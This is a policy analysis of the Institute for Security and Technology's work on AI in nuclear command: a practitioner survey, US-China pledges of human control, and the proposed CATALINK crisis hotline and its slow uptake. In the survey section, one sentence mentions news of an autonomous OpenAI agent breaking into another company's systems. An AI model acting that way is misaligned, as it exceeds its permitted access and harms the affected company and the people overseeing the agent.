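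The mix of people addresses one weakness of the 2023 study, its lack of Chinese and Russian perspectives. The group on different countries' views has 20 listed members, including specialists on China, Russia, India and Pakistan, though researchers cannot commit their governments to anything. The group on competition has twelve listed members, including Matthew Gentzel of Longview, which pays for the project, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another IST donor. There is no sign that the two have steered the group's findings, but their presence gives funders a more direct part in the work than IST's policy on editorial independence might suggest.

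IST promised final recommendations by late 2026. On 30 September, Cortino (2026) was still describing "emerging findings" in *IST at STRATCOM*. The team had discussed these findings that summer at a symposium held by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. IST does not appear to have published the final recommendations by early December.

### What American practitioners fear

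In September 2026 IST published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners. IST worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the project, and the Future of Life Institute funded it. The practitioners responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government.

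Almost all respondents (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not control nuclear command autonomously. This agreement is unsurprising because few people in any government publicly argue the opposite. The responses about escalation are more informative, with 54% expecting AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China and 7% expecting it to reduce that risk.

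Only 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, chose to answer the nuclear section. Half were concerned about putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command, 21% were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. When asked for the three greatest risks, 62% included mistaken or ambiguous AI output, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the mistaken output as "strategic warning" in one place and "recommendations" in another, so it is unclear whether respondents were more worried about false alarms or bad advice. In written answers, respondents' worst case was an accidental war, and several worried that a weaker state might build an automated retaliation system that malfunctioned.

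The same group favoured IST's general approach, with 72% supporting CBMs specific to AI and 62% wanting bans on particular uses. Only 26% supported relying on informal norms alone. Some respondents were willing to trust predictable, traceable programs but not language models whose answers an operator could not check in time.

These figures cannot be generalized to the whole profession. IST recruited respondents through its professional networks and asked contacts to suggest others, which its researchers acknowledge probably attracted people already worried about AI. All respondents were based in the United States. Even a random sample of the same size, 42 people, would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

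*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Respondents might have been more worried a month later.

### American and Chinese promises of human control

In November 2024, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement resembles IST's first group of measures, which had already included bilateral commitments on human involvement in launch decisions.

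There is no public evidence that either government drew on IST's list. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, four months before IST's study came out, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department bureau also commissioned CNA, an American research organisation, to write *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which recommended its own ways to reduce the risks.

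The Pentagon's earlier promise was in one respect broader than the 2024 joint statement, which covers only the decision itself. The promise covered "informing" a decision, which includes the warnings and advice that reach a president, where many of the dangers of AI arise.

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a wider understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that it concerned military decisions in general, not just nuclear ones. But in the remarks quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Bessent spoke of decisions made by "SI", apparently meaning superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the understanding covers the simpler AI that armed forces already use.

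It is also weaker in form. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention a human in every military decision. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

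The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". IST's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) includes one such rule in a scenario where states ban AI from changing or recommending nuclear target lists but let it help with logistics and force readiness. IST presented this as a possible future, not a proposal. The rule would restrict what AI may recommend to leaders as well as what it may do, which neither the 2024 statement nor the Shenzhen understanding clearly does.

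## Would a new crisis hotline help, and have governments taken up IST's ideas?

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does little to help leaders who cannot reach each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, and some of their messages took many hours to arrive. IST designed CATALINK as a last-resort communication line between the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states.

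### Who can call whom

The Cuban Missile Crisis led to the first nuclear hotline. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), a history that IST helped to publish, the United States proposed the link in December 1962, and it began working on 30 August 1963. It ran on teletype machines and has since moved to email. Other governments copied the idea.

Walker and Facini (2022) listed every hotline between nuclear-armed states that they could find in public sources for IST's *Atlas of Crisis Communications*. The 25 hotlines they found connect only ten of the 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states, and some of the hotlines no longer work.

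| Pair | Links listed | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | 5 | The line for avoiding clashes in Syria has closed |
| United States–China | 5 | Leaders have apparently never used theirs |
| India–Pakistan | 5 | Experts assume the line for nuclear incidents is obsolete; the terrorism line may never have opened |
| India–China | 3 | Miller thought the leaders' line was still pending in 2020 |
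| Russia–China | 2 | None noted |
| US–UK, US–India, Russia–UK, Russia–France, Russia–Israel | 1 each | The Russia–Israel line has in effect ceased |

The other 26 pairs have no publicly known line. Some hardly need one, since allies such as Britain and France talk often. The lack of a known line between the United States and North Korea is more worrying. Donald Trump said in 2018 that he had given Kim Jong Un a direct phone number, but Miller thinks it would be unreliable in a crisis.

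Nearly all of these lines also connect only two countries, while a crisis may involve more. American officials intervened to calm India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. Miller argues that the US–India line could help a president do so again, and would help more if there were also a US–Pakistan line.

IST also worries that the existing lines would fail when leaders most needed them. Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, pointed out in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals. According to IST's *About CATALINK*, cyber attacks, jamming and AI-generated audio and video now add to the danger. IST cites a Russian prankster who posed as the UN secretary-general in a phone call with Poland's president. A good mimic can do that without AI, but AI makes it much easier.

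### How CATALINK would carry a message

Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested a new kind of hotline at the January 2019 meeting on nuclear command. The design appeared in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), which IST co-wrote under its old name. Its two parts were the Puck, a small computer that only encrypts and sends short messages, and a relay network called the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System (ROCCS). IST's current description adds a Broker, which connects the two and chooses each message's route.

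Suppose one of country A's test missiles has gone off course, and A's president wants to tell B's that it carries no warhead.

1. Long before the crisis, A and B have exchanged secret keys in person. Each key is a string of characters that the users enter into their Pucks.
2. A's president, or an aide, switches on the Puck, which checks its own software as it starts. The user logs in with a password and a physical security key, then types the message.
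3. The Puck encrypts the text with the key that A shares with B, so no other country can read it.
4. The Broker picks a route. In peacetime this could be the ordinary internet, and in a crisis it could be satellite, cable or radio. If those have failed, ROCCS passes the message from one relay to the next until it reaches B.
5. B's Puck decrypts the message, and only then does A get a read receipt. B's staff translate the text.

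The designers estimated that this would take roughly ten minutes if B's operator was ready. A question and its answer would therefore take about twenty minutes, while an intercontinental missile can arrive in less than thirty. CATALINK would be of limited use once missiles were in the air, and more useful in the hours before an attack or for ending a war already under way. Leaders could save time by agreeing in advance on translated messages, including a code to warn that someone had compromised the system.

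ROCCS is a mesh network, in which every relay can pass on traffic for the others, so a message can go around any that an enemy has destroyed. The designers note that a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. They favoured relays on ships, which they thought would survive an attack best and meet the least resistance from regulators. The network would run all the time, partly because emergency equipment that nobody uses tends to fail. Constant encrypted traffic would also hide when two leaders started talking.

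The Puck's designers wanted as few chips and lines of code as possible, because any of them could contain a flaw or a hidden way in. They also chose published designs that every government could inspect. The core software, seL4, has a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. The proof does not cover the chip or the rest of the software, so IST also plans to invite outside experts to try to break in.

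Exchanging keys in person makes the system much harder to fool with a fake voice or video, and the type of encryption should also withstand quantum computers. But each pair of countries needs its own exchange, so connecting all nine leaders with one another would take 36 exchanges. One of these would be between Washington and Pyongyang, which would have to arrange it before a crisis.

### What exists so far

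A small part of the proposed hotline works. The public repository for Grosse's code, n2vi's *hotline*, describes a proof of concept that "has actually exchanged a few messages" but is still far from a usable product. The code is meant to give an international team something to discuss before professionals build the real system.

The global network appears to exist only as a plan. In 2020 the designers estimated that a first prototype would cost $10–12 million and that ROCCS would cost $18–22 million over two years, after which they hoped to launch it with the support of nine to fourteen states. In July 2026 IST was still calling CATALINK a "blueprint". A lack of money is one likely reason, since IST receives little from foreign governments.

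### Would leaders use it, and for what?

A new hotline won't help if nobody answers it. When NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the American and Chinese leaders did not use the hotline they had agreed on two years earlier. Lloyd Austin, as US defence secretary, complained that he could not get through to his Chinese counterparts. At an IST workshop in Geneva in February 2026, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official for the Indo-Pacific, argued that even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond, and that officials need authority to speak before the crisis begins (Institute for Security and Technology, *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, 2026).

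As a remedy, the designers want a daily test signal, regular rehearsals and an agreed time limit for replies. These measures would help if an operator had forgotten how to use the Puck or if a slow reply looked like hostility, but not if a government had decided to stay silent.

Leaders can also use a hotline to threaten each other. Miller describes how Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. President Johnson tried to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. Kosygin replied that Johnson's information about Israeli actions was wrong, and warned that Soviet action might bring the superpowers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger used the hotline "to keep up the pressure"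 on Moscow.

A leader could also lie. CATALINK's keys would show that a message came from B's Puck, but not that it was true. Patricia Lewis and colleagues, whom Miller quotes, concluded in 2014 that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want a way out of the crisis. IST replies that a line at least lets leaders share information when a misunderstanding could be disastrous. Miller largely agrees, calling the hotline an insurance policy worth having. The 1967 exchange supports both views. It made one moment of the crisis worse, but it also let Johnson explain his intentions within hours.

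It is hard to measure how much a hotline helps, even when it stays open. As tensions rose in spring 2025, India suspended its confidence-building measures with Pakistan, but IST's *Live at the United Nations* (2025) reports that their nuclear channel remained open. Sylvia Mishra of IST cited this as a sign of how much such lines matter. The channel did not prevent the two countries from fighting for four days that May, and it is unclear whether it helped end the fighting.

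### Can rivals trust the same equipment?

Governments may suspect that a device designed in California contains a back door. To address this, IST would supply only the plans, and each state would buy its own parts, build its own Pucks and check the published code. This is a good answer for the Puck, although a government without a chip industry would still have to trust a foreign factory. For such cases, the designers suggested a neutral manufacturer open to audit.

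That answer is weaker for ROCCS, which IST says the participating states would have to own and maintain together. Encryption would stop a state that ran a relay from reading other countries' messages, but not from switching the relay off. A mesh can survive the loss of some relays, so the states would need to spread the relays widely enough that no single member could cut off two others. The Puck and Broker would also need to connect to some national systems, which would give an attacker another way in.

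### Hardware or political will?

Governments can set up a hotline quickly when they want one. The Soviet Union and the United States needed less than nine months from the first formal proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that South Korea, Japan and the United States opened a three-way line in 2023, about three months after announcing it at a summit. But American officials were considering a hotline with China in 1971, and the two countries did not agree on one until the late 1990s, even though the technology was available throughout.

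This suggests that better equipment will not bring reluctant rivals together. IST accepts that the political moment for a multilateral line "may feel far off", but argues that the design should be ready when it comes. The history of the first hotline supports this argument. A proposal for a Washington–Moscow link existed by 1958, but the two governments adopted the idea only after the Cuban crisis frightened them. After another nuclear scare, leaders may not want to wait two years for engineers to develop a new system.

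The Geneva workshop on 18 February 2026 included an exercise about what happens without a reliable line of communication. Players advised four fictional nuclear-armed countries after damage to undersea cables had cut off the internet and secure military communications. As more systems failed, the players could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some tried to communicate through social media and public speeches, but the others found these hard to believe. Diplomats and go-betweens were more credible but slow.

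IST concluded that the lack of a trusted line could speed up escalation. That is plausible, but IST wrote the communications failures into the scenario, so the exercise could not show how likely they are. IST also reports no comparison group with a working line. Such a group might have calmed the crisis or used the line to make threats, as Kosygin did.

### Officials who came to talk

IST has good access to governments, but many of its meetings were about AI and had little to do with CATALINK. On 25 October 2023 it hosted Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state whose bureau had supported IST's study of AI in nuclear command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a private discussion with technology companies and researchers about AI safety, possible arms control and confidence-building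 measures. IST reported no agreement or new policy from the discussion.

In September 2024 IST held a side event at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The panel included Madeline Mortelmans of the US Defense Department and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, according to IST's *Artificial Intelligence Integration in NC3* (2024). The next day the summit adopted a non-binding declaration that humans should keep control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign. There is no evidence that IST's panel affected the text, which governments would normally have negotiated beforehand.

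The US Strategic Command symposium that Cortino described was another meeting about AI. It gave IST a chance to influence the people who run American nuclear forces, but IST's attendance does not mean they accepted its findings.

Contacts with China matter most for CATALINK, because a hotline without China would not cover one of the most dangerous rivalries. IST says the design draws on insight from all the nuclear weapon states, but it does not name the Chinese experts involved. Tong Zhao studies Chinese nuclear policy but works for an American think tank, so his place on the Seoul panel did not amount to contact with the Chinese government. The Perry-Shultz Center's exchanges with Chinese counterparts are about advanced AI. They may build useful relationships, but they do not show that China is interested in a hotline.

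The Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, IST's training programme for mid-career professionals, is a slower way to influence policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Call for Applications* (2026) sets a deadline of 8 January 2027 for the 2027 group and describes a "global network" of people who can turn AI developments into policy. Some participants may one day run the offices that IST now lobbies for meetings, but their attendance does not commit any government to act.

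### Switzerland and Germany pay, and fifty countries endorse the general idea

Switzerland and Germany have gone further, promising money and political support through 2027. Germany also gave CATALINK a grant in 2022. On the project's website, IST quotes Katrin Shimizu of the German foreign ministry, who calls IST's work on nuclear risks "groundbreaking". This is a real endorsement, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and the hotline is meant for the leaders of the nine countries that do.

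The two governments also helped IST reach other governments. On 30 April 2025 they sponsored its event at the United Nations in New York, during preparations for the next review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Switzerland then paid for a dinner with the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and heads of delegation from countries with and without nuclear weapons. At a closed meeting in the French mission, IST's Sahil Shah recommended work on crisis communications. Shah also advised the Swiss delegation, so Swiss support for IST's ideas is not entirely independent.

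The review conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) still found encouraging signs. Fifty countries supported a Swiss statement that praised crisis channels, among other measures. A group that included the United States and Britain asked for "crisis-proof communication lines", and the failed draft also mentioned crisis communications.

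The American and British request is the closest nuclear-armed states have come to an endorsement. But they asked for better lines in general, and could also get those by upgrading the ones they have. IST's commentary goes too far in concluding that the conference "showed that consensus is still possible", since fifty countries are only about a quarter of the treaty's 191 members. Still, crisis communications do not seem to have caused the conference's failure. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame quarrels among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

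The treaty is also an awkward place to build a nine-country hotline, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The other five nuclear-armed states have their own forum, the P5 process. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes that forum as a crucial route to progress on crisis communication, but reports that dialogue among the five has stalled in recent years.

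### Has any nuclear-armed state agreed to use CATALINK?

No government has publicly taken up IST's proposed hotline, and none appears to have agreed to test it. IST says that it has "briefed a number of states" with and without nuclear weapons. It publicises its diplomatic work in some detail and would have good reason to announce a first user.

Britain and France could test a pair of Pucks after a single exchange of keys, without waiting for the mesh network or for all nine nuclear-armed states to join. The designers intended the Puck to work over the ordinary internet in peacetime, and IST thinks the system would be useful even if only some of those states adopted it. The trial would show whether the two governments' security services could accept the design, but not whether rivals would answer each other in a crisis.
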